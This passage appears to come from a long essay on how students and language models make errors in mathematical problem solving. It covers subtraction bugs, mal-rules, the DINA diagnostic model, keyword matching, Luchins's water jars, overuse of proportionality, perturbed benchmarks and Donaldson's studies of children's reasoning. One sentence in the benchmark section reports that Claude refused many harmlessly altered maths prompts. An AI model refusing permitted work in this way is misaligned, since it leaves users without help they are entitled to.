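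VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, gives an example from a real test. The pupils' textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the column to borrow from is both the adjacent column and the leftmost one. A pupil who remembers both descriptions gets stuck on 365 − 109, because the adjacent column is the tens and the leftmost is the hundreds. Borrowing from the hundreds gives 166, borrowing from the tens gives the correct 256, and adding ten to the units without reducing another column gives 266. The pupil used all three repairs on one test, skipping the reduction on three problems, borrowing correctly on the next two, and borrowing from the leftmost column on seven later ones. No single bug describes the whole test, and the two correct answers didn't mean that the pupil had mastered borrowing.

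Other pupils are more consistent. VanLehn reports that they often show the same bug two days later, and that a few still have it after six months. In one set of tests the proportion of pupils with stable bugs fell with age:

| Grade | Stable bugs | No bugs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| Fourth | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| Fifth | 13% | 60% | 27% |

The fall is mostly because more of the older pupils had learned to subtract. But among pupils who weren't free of bugs, the share with stable bugs also fell, from about 60% in third grade to 44% in fourth and 33% in fifth. A diagnosis that assumes a stable bug would therefore have fit a smaller share of the struggling pupils in the older classes.

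The original repair theory couldn't easily explain why a bug would last, since a repair gets the pupil past an impasse without changing the underlying procedure. VanLehn suggests that pupils learn from their own repaired solutions as they do from a teacher's worked examples. A pupil who borrows from the leftmost column a few times may come to treat this as the rule. VanLehn also argues that many bugs appear because researchers test children on problems they haven't yet learned to do, and that such bugs may be signs of healthy learning. In that case, teachers might not need to treat every bug, though only remediation experiments could settle that.

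### Missing rules and mal-rules

A simpler account explains bugs without impasses and repairs. As Langley and colleagues describe it, Young and O'Shea (1981) wrote subtraction as a set of rules, each with a condition and an action. For instance, one rule might be to borrow if the bottom digit is larger than the top digit. Young and O'Shea could reproduce many of the common bugs by deleting one or two rules and running the rest. For other bugs, they had to add rules that apply an ordinary action under the wrong condition, such as copying down the bottom digit when the top digit is zero.

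Young and O'Shea's account is easier to apply than repair theory because the researcher doesn't have to work out where a pupil would get stuck, but it is weaker as an explanation. Brown and VanLehn object that not every change to the rules yields a plausible bug, so the researcher has to pick the changes that do. For example, one change makes the pupil borrow in every column. Young and O'Shea suggest that this might result from a series of examples that all required borrowing. That could reasonably explain how a child acquires the bug, but nothing in the rules distinguishes this change from ones that no child would make.

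Derek Sleeman took a similar approach to algebra. His diagnostic program contained both correct rules for solving equations and incorrect ones, which he called mal-rules. VanLehn explains that Sleeman wanted a term that described an error without assuming a cause. For example, a pupil who moves a number to the other side of an equation without changing its sign turns 2x + 3 = 11 into 2x = 14 and answers 7 instead of 4. The mal-rule predicts 16/3 for 3x + 2 = 14, whether the pupil believes that signs never change or has merely copied a half-remembered pattern. The term is still used, for instance in MalruleLib, a recent collection of mal-rules written as runnable code.

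Compiling a bug library is laborious. By the early 1980s researchers had listed 68 bugs for adding fractions and 57 for adding and subtracting signed numbers, and each list came from a separate study. Langley and colleagues tried to avoid this work with a program called ACM. They gave it basic actions, such as adding ten to a digit or moving one column to the left, and it searched for a sequence of actions that led to the pupil's answer. It then looked for conditions that would explain why the pupil took each action. They estimated that an unrestricted search on a four-column problem would take more than eleven days, but they cut this to about a minute by excluding implausible actions.

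ACM produced plausible rules for all eleven of the most common subtraction bugs. However, Langley and colleagues generated the answers by applying each bug perfectly to twenty problems, so the result doesn't show how well ACM would diagnose children who also make slips. In *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (2018), Feldman, Cho and colleagues likewise infer from answers how pupils have wrongly combined basic skills, without a hand-made list of faulty procedures.

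### How many children the programs can diagnose

Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that the early programs for diagnosing subtraction errors found no diagnosis for about half of the children they analysed. This is roughly consistent with VanLehn's figures, in which stable bugs accounted for between a third and 60% of the pupils who had any trouble.

A program might fail because the pupil has a bug that isn't in the library, switches between repairs, or makes so many slips that no bug fits well. A pupil may also work out the correct method halfway through the test. Orey criticises DEBUGGY because it could classify a child who was learning in this way as inconsistent. He adds that only 2 of the 51 test papers in Young and O'Shea's study showed such a change. Both of those children had gone from a consistent error to the correct method, so the figure is little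 evidence of how often pupils exchange one wrong method for another.

A library may also fit one class better than another. *An Analysis of Middle-School Math Errors Across Schools* quotes an earlier comparison of three groups, in which the rules that explained the most errors had "surprisingly little overlap". But it also describes a question whose correct answer was 130. At each of three schools, about 35% of the pupils answered 126, about half of those who got it wrong. Some errors are evidently common to many schools, even if a full library isn't.

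Even a successful diagnosis may leave out much of what a teacher wants to know. Orey and Burton compared children's error patterns with the results of a broader examination of their mathematical understanding. They found no relationship between the two and considered the broader examination more suitable for diagnosis. In an earlier study, Orey gave five eight-year-olds a subtraction test and then interviewed them individually. He also found no clear connection, but he recommended that future programs use both approaches. Five children are too few to rule out a connection, but the lack of one wouldn't be surprising, since a child could understand what subtraction means and still subtract incorrectly on paper, or follow the written method without understanding it.

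### Treating answers as uncertain evidence

DEBUGGY allowed for some slips, but it still started from a procedure assumed to produce the pupil's answers. Kikumi Tatsuoka of the University of Illinois developed a statistical approach that uses a pupil's answers to estimate which explanations are more probable.

Her group had begun with exact rules too. Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues (1980), in *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, studied the addition and subtraction of positive and negative numbers. For addition, they considered three ways of finding the size of the answer and six ways of choosing its sign, which make 18 combinations. Suppose a pupil answers +11 to −5 + 6. Three combinations fit, all of which add 5 and 6. The pupil then answers +16 to +7 + −9. Three combinations fit again, but only adding the sizes and always writing a plus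 sign fits both answers. This combination also predicts the pupil's third answer, +7 to −3 + −4.

Wrong rules can also produce right answers. A pupil who always adds the absolute values and takes the sign of the number with the larger absolute value will correctly give −19 for −14 + −5. Tatsuoka and colleagues found that some pupils got as many as 27 of the 64 answers on a test right by using wrong rules. They also found that many pupils switched rules, and that pupils who had been taught differently made different errors. They therefore doubted that a single network like BUGGY's could serve every class.

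Tatsuoka (1987), in *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis*, combined this work with item-response theory, the standard mathematics of large-scale testing. In its usual form, the theory gives the probability that a pupil of ability θ answers a problem correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7a(θ − b)))

Here b is the difficulty of the problem and a measures how sharply it separates stronger pupils from weaker ones. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If a is 1 and the pupil's ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance rises to about 85%. But two pupils with the same estimated ability, θ, may have got different problems wrong for different reasons, and θ alone doesn't show this.

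Tatsuoka's rule space method plots each pupil's pattern of right and wrong answers by the pupil's estimated ability and by how unusual the pattern is for someone of that ability. The researcher works out in advance which pattern each known error would produce and plots that too. The pattern of a pupil who makes one of these errors will usually fall near that error's point, with slips accounting for the distance. The method then uses Bayes' rule to choose the most probable error, based on how well each one explains the answers and how common it is.

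As in the tank problem, a wrong procedure can give the right answer for some numbers. Tatsuoka describes pupils who, when they need to borrow to subtract fractions, always add 10 to the numerator of the first fraction. For 3 2/10 − 1 5/10, they change the first number to 2 12/10 and correctly get 1 7/10, so a test with only tenths would miss the error. For 3 1/5 − 1 3/5, they change the first number to 2 11/5 instead of 2 6/5 and get 1 8/5 instead of 1 3/5.

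### The DINA model

Later statistical models describe pupils by the skills they have. The models start from a table, usually called a Q-matrix, in which the test designer marks the skills each problem requires. The table below is a Q-matrix for four subtraction problems, with one pupil's results added.

| Problem | Needs borrowing | Needs borrowing across zero | Pupil's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
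| 81 − 38 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 62 − 44 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 904 − 237 | 1 | 1 | Wrong |
| 306 − 187 | 1 | 1 | Wrong |

A widely used model of this kind is DINA, which stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that a pupil needs every skill marked for a problem. The noise comes from two parameters. The slip parameter s is the probability that a pupil who has all the required skills nevertheless answers wrongly. The guess parameter g is the probability that a pupil who lacks at least one of them answers correctly, whether by luck or by a wrong method that happens to work. The probability of a correct answer is

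P = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

where η is 1 if the pupil has all the required skills and 0 otherwise. The formula reduces to 1 − s for a pupil who has them and to g for one who doesn't.

Suppose s is 0.1 and g is 0.2 for all four problems, though in practice software estimates these values from the answers of many pupils. Suppose also that nobody can borrow across zero without being able to borrow, and that the three remaining kinds of pupil are equally common. Multiplying the probabilities of the pupil's four results gives the following diagnosis.

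| Skills | Probability of these four results | Probability of this diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0256 | 5% |
| Borrowing only | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.5184 | 94% |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0081 | 1% |

The pupil almost certainly can borrow but can't borrow across zero. If the pupil had also got 62 − 44 wrong, the probability of having neither skill would have risen to 64%, and the probability of having only the first would have fallen to 36%. Four problems are too few for a secure diagnosis, but the model's probabilities show how uncertain the diagnosis is.

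Tatsuoka had reservations about models that sort pupils into fixed classes, as DINA does. The researcher must choose the classes beforehand, every pupil must belong to exactly one, and reliable estimates require a lot of data. The number of classes also grows quickly with the number of skills, and ten skills allow 1,024 combinations. A pupil who changes methods partway through the test still receives a single diagnosis.

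### Estimating misconceptions as well as skills

DINA records which skills a pupil lacks, but not what the pupil does instead, which is what a bug or mal-rule describes. Several extensions try to recover this missing information. Bug-DINO replaces the skills in the table with misconceptions, and lowers a pupil's chance of success on a problem if the pupil has any of the misconceptions marked for it. A model that Kuo, Chen and de la Torre published in 2018 includes both skills and misconceptions. Each problem has four probabilities of success, depending on whether the pupil has all the necessary skills and whether the pupil has any relevant misconception.

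Tatsuoka's fraction problems show how such a model might work. About 2.8% of the pupils in the study she cites always added 10. Suppose that these pupils have a 20% chance of getting a problem with fifths right, and that all the others know the correct method and have a 90% chance. Pupils with the misconception are then eight times as likely as the others to get such a problem wrong. But because the misconception is rare, a teacher who diagnosed it from a single wrong answer would be right only 19% of the time. The probability that a pupil has the misconception rises to 65% after two wrong answers and 94% after three.

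The two methods that give 55 for 81 − 36 are harder to tell apart. One pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and another borrows without reducing the next column. Both get every problem that requires borrowing wrong and every other problem right, so a model that uses only whether each answer was right or wrong cannot distinguish them, however many problems they do.

Distinguishing the two pupils requires knowing which wrong answer each gave. Bradshaw and Templin's 2014 model uses this information in multiple-choice tests, where each wrong option can correspond to one or more misconceptions. For 81 − 38, a test designer could offer 57 and 53 as separate options. For 81 − 36, both pupils' procedures give 55, so the question could not distinguish them.

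## Choosing a procedure that does not apply

A solver makes a wrong procedure choice by correctly carrying out a method that doesn't suit the problem. The test is whether the same steps would correctly solve some other problem. Averaging the two times in the tank problem counts, because some problems do ask for an average. Writing 1/2 ÷ 1/6 = 2 doesn't count, because the division is wrong in any problem. Nor does taking the smaller digit from the larger in 81 − 38, where the pupil is right to subtract but does it wrongly.

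One can invent a problem to fit almost any calculation, so the other problem should be one the solver could plausibly have met. Even then, the test doesn't rule out structural misframing, because the solution that ignores the drain also passes it. Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues (1988), in *The Role of Understanding in Solving Word Problems*, found that children's wrong answers were often correct solutions to the problems as they had misunderstood them. To separate the two errors, a teacher can again ask what the drain does to the water level. A solver who explains this correctly and then averages the times has chosen the wrong procedure.

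### Matching on keywords

In 1987, Lewis and Mayer gave undergraduates problems that compared two quantities. *Computational requirement and the misunderstanding of language inconsistent word problems* (Bestgen, 2009) reproduces one of them. Petrol at Shell costs $1.12 a gallon, which is 5 cents less than at Texaco, and the solver has to find the cost of 3 gallons at Texaco. Texaco is more expensive, so the answer is 3 × $1.17 = $3.51. A solver who sees "less" and subtracts gets 3 × $1.07 = $3.21.

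Lewis and Mayer found that 13% of the undergraduates made this reversal error when the keyword suggested the wrong operation, but less than 1% did when it suggested the right one, as in "Texaco is 5 cents more than Shell". Researchers call this difference the consistency effect. Weak arithmetic can't explain it, because the arithmetic is the same in both versions.

*Comprehension of Arithmetic Word Problems* (Hegarty, Mayer and Monk, 1995) attributes the effect to a difference in strategy. Unsuccessful solvers turn the numbers and keywords directly into a calculation. Successful solvers first work out the situation, such as which petrol station charges more, and plan the calculation from that. Eye-tracking supported this account, because unsuccessful solvers spent more time looking at numbers and keywords and less time on the background information. When recalling the problems, they also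 more often kept the keyword but reversed the relation, as if the problem had said that Texaco was 5 cents less than Shell. This fits keyword matching, but some of them may have misread the sentence from the start. In that case, subtraction was the right operation for the problem they had in mind, and their error was misframing.

The effect also appears in children, though not for every keyword. *The consistency effect depends on markedness* (Van der Schoot, Bakker Arkema and colleagues, 2009) compared the 20 strongest and 20 weakest solvers among 60 Dutch pupils aged 10 to 12. The weaker pupils made more errors when "less than" was misleading, but when "more than" was misleading they only reread the problem more. Evidently, these pupils could work out the situation when the wording was simple enough.

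More demanding calculations can also make a solver rely on keywords. Bestgen gave 53 psychology students two problems with a misleading "less" to solve in their heads, one with round numbers and the other with awkward ones. Bestgen counted any answer close to the result of reversing the operation as a reversal, so that small arithmetic slips didn't affect the count. The students made 13 reversals with round numbers and 21 with awkward ones. Among those whose answers to both problems were clear enough to classify, 14 made exactly one reversal, 13 of them with the awkward numbers. In a second experiment, 101 students had no time limit, but one of their two problems required extra calculations after the comparison. They made 17 reversals on that problem and 4 on the other. A student who reverses the operation only when the arithmetic is hard probably doesn't have a false belief about the word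 "less".

### Sorting problems by their surface features

Solvers may also choose a method based on the objects in a problem. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems to eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The participants sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without pencil or paper to work out the solutions.

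Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and both sorted the problems much the same way when they repeated the task. But they grouped different problems together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight PhD students paired two problems that looked quite different but could both be solved by conservation of energy. Six also paired two problems that required Newton's second law.

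Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the relevant physical law varied separately. Two of these differed only in the final question but required different laws. One undergraduate sorted the problems entirely by appearance, putting two problems under conservation of energy because they mentioned energy, although both required conservation of momentum. A physics professor who had already thought about how to solve the problems classified all but one as the researchers had.

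These participants sorted problems without solving them, so the results suggest how a novice might come to use the wrong law but not how often this happens. The contrast between novices and experts may also be less sharp than it seems. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that surface similarity misled experts too, although they relied mainly on the underlying principles. In *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer report that attempts to replicate the original result often fail because it depends heavily on the choice of problems. If every problem with a spring also needs conservation of energy, for example, sorting by objects and sorting by laws produce the same groups.

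### Persisting with a method that has just worked

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed that a few minutes of practice can make people overuse a method. His subjects had to measure out a given amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. The solution to every practice problem was to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice. The table shows one practice problem, as given in Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), followed by three later ones.

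| Problem | A | B | C | Target | Result of B − A − 2C | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| Critical | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 (wrong) | A − C |

After the practice problems, 83% of solutions to the critical problems used the long method. This wasted effort but still gave the right amount, so these solutions did not use a wrong procedure. On the "extinction" problem, where the long method fails, 64% of those who had practised found no solution, compared with 5% of a control group who had not. The 64% includes both people who got stuck and people who answered with the old formula.

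Luchins reported informally that further practice made no difference. Crooks and McNeil tested this by giving people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. They found that flexibility on later problems fell steadily as practice increased.

### Assuming that quantities are proportional

Years of schooling can make some procedures habitual, such as scaling one quantity in proportion to another, and pupils then use them where they don't apply. Suppose a gardener takes 2 hours to mow a square lawn with sides of 20 metres, and a pupil is asked how long a square lawn with sides of 60 metres would take. A pupil who triples the time answers 6 hours, but the larger lawn has nine times the area and takes 18 hours. Tripling the time would be correct if the lawn were three times as long but equally wide.

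Dirk De Bock, Wim Van Dooren, Lieven Verschaffel and colleagues gave Flemish pupils proportional and non-proportional problems about enlarged squares, circles and irregular shapes. Pupils aged 12 and 13 solved 92% of the proportional problems but only 2% of the non-proportional ones. Pupils aged 15 and 16 did not do much better on the non-proportional problems. There were about 160 pupils in each age group.

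Pupils also overuse proportion outside geometry. The chance of rolling a six is 1/6, so a pupil might double it to get the chance of at least one six in two rolls. The correct answer is 11/36, slightly less than the 12/36 that doubling gives. For seven rolls, the same method gives 7/6, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

The form of the question may encourage the error. Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues (2004), in *Students' Overreliance on Proportionality*, found it in primary-school pupils solving "missing-value" problems, which give three numbers and ask for a fourth. Teachers and textbooks often use this format to teach proportion, so pupils may associate it with the method. Pupils resisted the error better when the researchers rewrote missing-value problems about enlarged shapes as comparisons. Drawings and hints also helped, but in some experiments only a few pupils changed their approach.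 Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues (2005), in *Students' Overreliance on Linearity*, suspected that typical school word problems contributed to the error, and found that students did much better when the researchers presented the task differently.

### Telling a wrong choice from a knowledge gap

A pupil who answers 6 hours for the larger lawn may not know how to calculate an area. To find out, the teacher can tell the pupil which method to use: "Work out the area of each lawn first." A pupil who then gets 400 and 3,600 square metres and answers 18 hours knew the necessary mathematics but had not chosen to use it. A pupil who still can't calculate the areas has a knowledge gap.

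A control group can provide similar evidence. Since 95% of Luchins's control group solved the extinction problem, few of the people who had practised are likely to have been unable to subtract one jar from another. Their recent practice explains their failures much better.

The hint should name the method without carrying out any of it. A hint such as "The second lawn is nine times as big" would give away most of the solution. Even a good hint may correct more than the choice of method. If the pupil had pictured the gardener mowing along one edge, the instruction to compare areas would also correct that picture. Success after the hint therefore rules out a gap in technique, but not structural misframing.

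Choosing the wrong method is partly a knowledge gap, since knowing a method includes knowing when it applies. But distinguishing this error from not knowing how to carry out a method still matters for teaching. A pupil who can calculate areas when told to needs practice in recognising when to do so, and would gain little from another lesson on calculating them.

The same question arises for language models. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions with an unstated physical constraint, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Walking is usually sensible for a short trip, but the car has to be there to be washed. Models averaged 40% on these questions. *BrainBench* argues that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it in context. Asking each model separately whether a car must be at the car wash would test that explanation.

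### How practice can hide the error

A pupil who always subtracts will get full marks on a worksheet where every problem requires subtraction, without having to choose a method. Lindvall (1982) objected to such exercises in *Teaching the Solution of Arithmetic Story Problems as a True Problem-Solving Task* because children can mechanically apply whichever operation they are studying.

Keyword matching can go unnoticed for the same reason. A pupil who relies on keywords will solve all ten comparison problems on a worksheet if the keywords always suggest the right operation, but only five if half the keywords are misleading. Hardy, Douglas and colleagues note in *How Keywords Impact Word-Problem Performance* that teachers often tell pupils to look for keywords. A worksheet without misleading keywords would make this seem like good advice. Similarly, if the Flemish pupils had seen only proportional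 problems, a score of 92% would have suggested that they understood when to use proportion.

Such practice may also strengthen the habit, as it did in Crooks and McNeil's experiment. A test can reveal the error only if it includes some problems where the usual method fails, preferably ones that look much like those where it works.

### Altered problems for language models

Researchers have built tests of this kind for language models by changing familiar problems so that the usual solution no longer applies. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard variation of each. Both kept most of the original wording but had new answers, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the old one. The original method still worked on the simple version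 but not on the hard one.

All 18 models did worst on the hard versions. The table shows the percentage of problems that five of them solved.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

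In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random to present, and the solver must find the chance that the three are sitting in a row. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 possible rows, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and each presenter must sit next to the one before. The person in the middle of the row must go second, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its wrong attempts, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

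Huang and colleagues checked 20 errors by hand and estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from carrying over part of the original problem. These percentages are rough because the sample was small, and they include errors other than choosing the wrong procedure. Some models reused an old technique, but others assumed an old condition still held, which is closer to misframing. In another case, o1-mini solved an equation correctly but listed several solutions instead of only the smallest, because the original problem had asked for all of them.

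Huang and colleagues also gave models the original problem and its solution as a worked example. For the larger models, this corrected many wrong answers to the hard versions but made many right ones wrong, and most models' accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points. These new errors resemble the failures on Luchins's extinction problem, where a solution that had worked before also interfered. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025), by contrast, found that worked examples improved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o on equivalence problems but didn't change the number of steps they took.

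Later tests have found similar failures in newer models. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered versions, the models gave answers that relied on a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop in accuracy and usually interpreted the altered riddles literally.

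None of these models used extended reasoning, which might have helped by letting them work through a problem at length before answering. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on classic probability puzzles and disguised versions of them, and models that didn't reason step by step did worst. The study also included an altered Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a contestant chooses one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door without a prize. Switching to the remaining door then wins two times out of three. In the altered version, the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching.

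But extended reasoning doesn't always prevent the error. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives examples in which OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-32B, both designed to reason at length, returned to familiar solutions on altered competition problems and logic puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that, more often than not, they kept the original reasoning even when the changes had made the problem trivial.

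In advanced mathematics, the inapplicable procedure may be a theorem. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examined eight proofs written by a language model and found an unsupported assumption in every one. In one case, the model used a real theorem in a setting that the theorem doesn't cover. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) classifies such errors as "theorem misapplication", but also uses that label when a model fails to check a theorem's conditions. If those conditions hold, the proof has a gap, but the model didn't choose the wrong procedure.

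### Whether the altered problems are just harder

A fall in accuracy doesn't show that models chose the wrong method, because the altered problems may be harder. This is a serious objection to *MATH-Perturb*, where the PhD students deliberately wrote hard versions that required more advanced skills, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial, which made it harder to factorise. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the changes made the problems more complex.

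The error check allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. o1-mini failed 60 of the 279 hard versions. If 40% of those failures came from carrying over part of the original problem, they would account for 24 problems, or 8.6% of the hard versions. Accuracy fell by 15.8 percentage points between the original and hard versions, so nearly half of the drop would have another cause, probably the greater difficulty of the problems.

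The riddles provide stronger evidence because people found the altered versions easier. Fascendini and colleagues gave six items each to 100 adults, who solved 50.5% of the original riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. To check whether the models had memorised the originals, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each riddle and asked for the rest. Models did better on riddles they had memorised but worse on the altered versions of those riddles. This pattern is hard to explain if the altered versions were just harder.

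*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on 97 well-known puzzles and trivial versions of them, and every model did much better on the originals. For 64 of the trivial versions, the researchers also wrote counterparts that kept the logic but changed the setting. If a model fails a trivial puzzle in its familiar setting but solves it in a new one, the difficulty of the logic can't explain the failure.

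Problems with no solution are less informative, partly because recognising that a problem has no answer is a different skill from choosing a method that works. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5's accuracy on one olympiad problem fell from 100% to 10% when experts made it unanswerable, but this is a selected example rather than an average.

Strong models also cope fairly well when only the text is disrupted. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. The leading models were mostly unaffected, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. The accuracy of open-weight models fell by up to 54% on average. When these weaker models do worse on an altered problem, the drop might therefore come from the unfamiliar text as well as from a wrong choice of method.

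## Treating interacting parts of a problem as independent

A solver can know every operation a problem needs and still go wrong by treating each part as if the others weren't there. Donaldson (1956), in *The Relevance to the Theory of Intelligence Testing*, found this error repeatedly in Edinburgh schoolchildren. She thought that intelligence tests recorded too little about how children reached their answers. She chose 20 children aged about 12 with nearly equal scores on two such tests and gave each child 15 problems in an interview of about an hour. The children thought aloud while she wrote down everything they said.

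### Ages, heights and brothers

In one problem, Betty is 15, three years older than one of two girls, May and Jean, and five years older than the other. May is older than Jean, so May is 12 and Jean is 10. Twelve of the 20 children worked this out. One child made May 12 but subtracted both 3 and 5 from 15 to make Jean 7, as if the five-year gap started from May's age. Both gaps start from Betty's age, so the longer one includes the shorter. Donaldson saw the same difficulty in three other answers.

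A problem about heights had the same structure. Dick is 5 feet 4 inches tall. He is 6 inches taller than one boy and 2 inches taller than another, and Harry is taller than Tom. A girl called Rita correctly put Tom at 4 feet 10 inches. She then subtracted another 2 inches, got 4 feet 8 inches and said, "I must be wrong somewhere," but couldn't find the mistake.

Donaldson also used problems without numbers. One asked what follows from "My brother has one brother" and "He has no sisters". Nine children correctly concluded that the speaker was a boy. Ten decided that the speaker had two brothers, because they took the brother's brother to be a third person rather than the speaker. In a letter series that began KL, JK, IJ, each pair shares a letter with the one before, so the next two pairs are HI and GH. One girl continued with GH and EF, which share no letters with their neighbours.

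Donaldson called this error "rigid separation" of a problem's components, which leaves no room for one to overlap or contain another. She also applied the description to faulty logic. When the children were told to suppose that everyone born in July was lazy and that Bob was lazy, most concluded that Bob was born in July, and none chose the correct answer, that we would not know. These children had merged two groups that they should have kept distinct. Donaldson included this error because they, too, had failed to see that one group could lie inside a larger one. The similarity is real, but "separation" is a loose name for a class that includes merging groups.

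### Failures of reasoning and failures to reason

Three other errors recurred. Some children reversed a relation, for example by giving May's age as 20 because Betty was five years older. Others narrowed a problem to two possibilities and picked one without a reason, or kept a conclusion that they could see was contradictory. One boy, William, was decoding words on the theory that each code letter stood for a nearby letter. When he reached a word that didn't fit, he paused for a long time and then carried on as if it did.

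Donaldson described rigid separation and reversed relations as failures *of* reasoning, and William's persistence as a failure *to* reason. Unsupported choices were harder to classify. Some children admitted that they were guessing, but one girl said that May was 12 before anyone had told her which girl was older, and seemed surprised when Donaldson asked how she knew.

The distinction matters for diagnosis because failures of reasoning tend to produce a few predictable answers, such as 7 for Jean's age, while failures to reason can produce almost any answer. A test writer can therefore design a question to detect failures of reasoning but will struggle to exclude failures to reason. Donaldson warned that even a predictable answer is never conclusive, because another child may always reach it another way.

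A failure of reasoning doesn't always mean that the child can't grasp the relation. Donaldson compared rigid separation to an experiment by Jean Piaget, in which children under seven saw a box of wooden beads, most of them brown and a few white. They usually said that there were more brown beads than wooden ones. Piaget thought that they lost sight of the whole when they attended to its parts. But Parenting Science's *Preschool cognitive development* describes a 1976 study by Markman and Seibert that used a bunch of green and purple grapes. Children did significantly better when asked whether a person would get more food by eating the whole bunch or only the green grapes. Donaldson's own problems gave the ages and heights in long sentences, and she similarly thought that shorter ones might have prevented some of the errors.

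### Structural, arbitrary and executive errors

In her 1963 book *A Study of Children's Thinking*, Donaldson sorted errors into three classes. Maharaj (2014), in *An APOS Analysis of Natural Science Students’ Understanding of Integration*, gives the definitions:

| Class | Definition | Example from the tank problem |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Failure to appreciate the relationships in the problem, or to grasp a principle essential to the solution | Assumes that the open drain has no effect on the filling time |
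| Arbitrary | Failure to take account of the constraints given | Decides that the drain opens when the tank is full |
| Executive | Failure to carry out the manipulations, though the solver may understand the principles | Writes 1/2 ÷ 1/6 = 2 |

The structural class is wider than structural misframing because it also includes failures to grasp an essential principle. Not knowing that rates exist is such a failure, but it would count as a knowledge gap in most of the taxonomies discussed so far.

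Orton (1983), in *Students' Understanding of Differentiation*, used the three classes to analyse interviews with 110 students aged 16 to 22. Only four failed the routine task of differentiating x² − 4x + 1, but many more had trouble with what a rate of change means. In one task, water flowed into a tank so that its depth rose by 2 units per unit of time. When asked for the rate of change at time 2½, 22 students answered 5, the depth at that moment. Orton considered this error structural. The students had calculated correctly but confused a quantity with the rate at which it changes.

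Even an interviewer can find the classes hard to apply. Maharaj first took one student's wrong integral of an exponential function as evidence of a structural error. In the interview, the student initially saw nothing wrong with his work, then said "I switched them up" and gave the correct rule. That sounds more like an executive error, though the researcher's questions may have helped him remember the rule.

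### Measuring the missing interaction

For some problems, it is possible to calculate exactly what a solver leaves out by treating two parts as independent. Let f(a, b) be the outcome when the parts have sizes a and b, with zero meaning that a part is absent. The interaction between them is

f(a, b) − f(a, 0) − f(0, b) + f(0, 0)

A solver who treats two parts of a problem as independent assumes that their interaction is zero, and so answers f(a, 0) + f(0, b) − f(0, 0). The solver subtracts f(0, 0), the outcome with neither part, because the separate outcomes f(a, 0) and f(0, b) both include it.

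A solver who treats the 3 and 4 in (3 + 4)² as independent will square them separately and answer 9 + 16 = 25. The correct answer is 49. The missing 24 is the interaction between the two numbers, which equals 2ab for any (a + b)².

The formula also fits the child who gave Jean's age as 7. The outcome is the number of years between Betty and the youngest girl. The two gaps are 3 and 5 years separately but span only 5 years together, so the interaction is 5 − 3 − 5 + 0 = −3. It is negative because the gaps overlap by three years, which the child counted twice. Similarly, doubling 1/6 to find the chance of at least one six in two rolls counts the case of two sixes twice, so the interaction is −1/36. The rolls are statistically independent, since neither affects the other, but their contributions to the answer still overlap.

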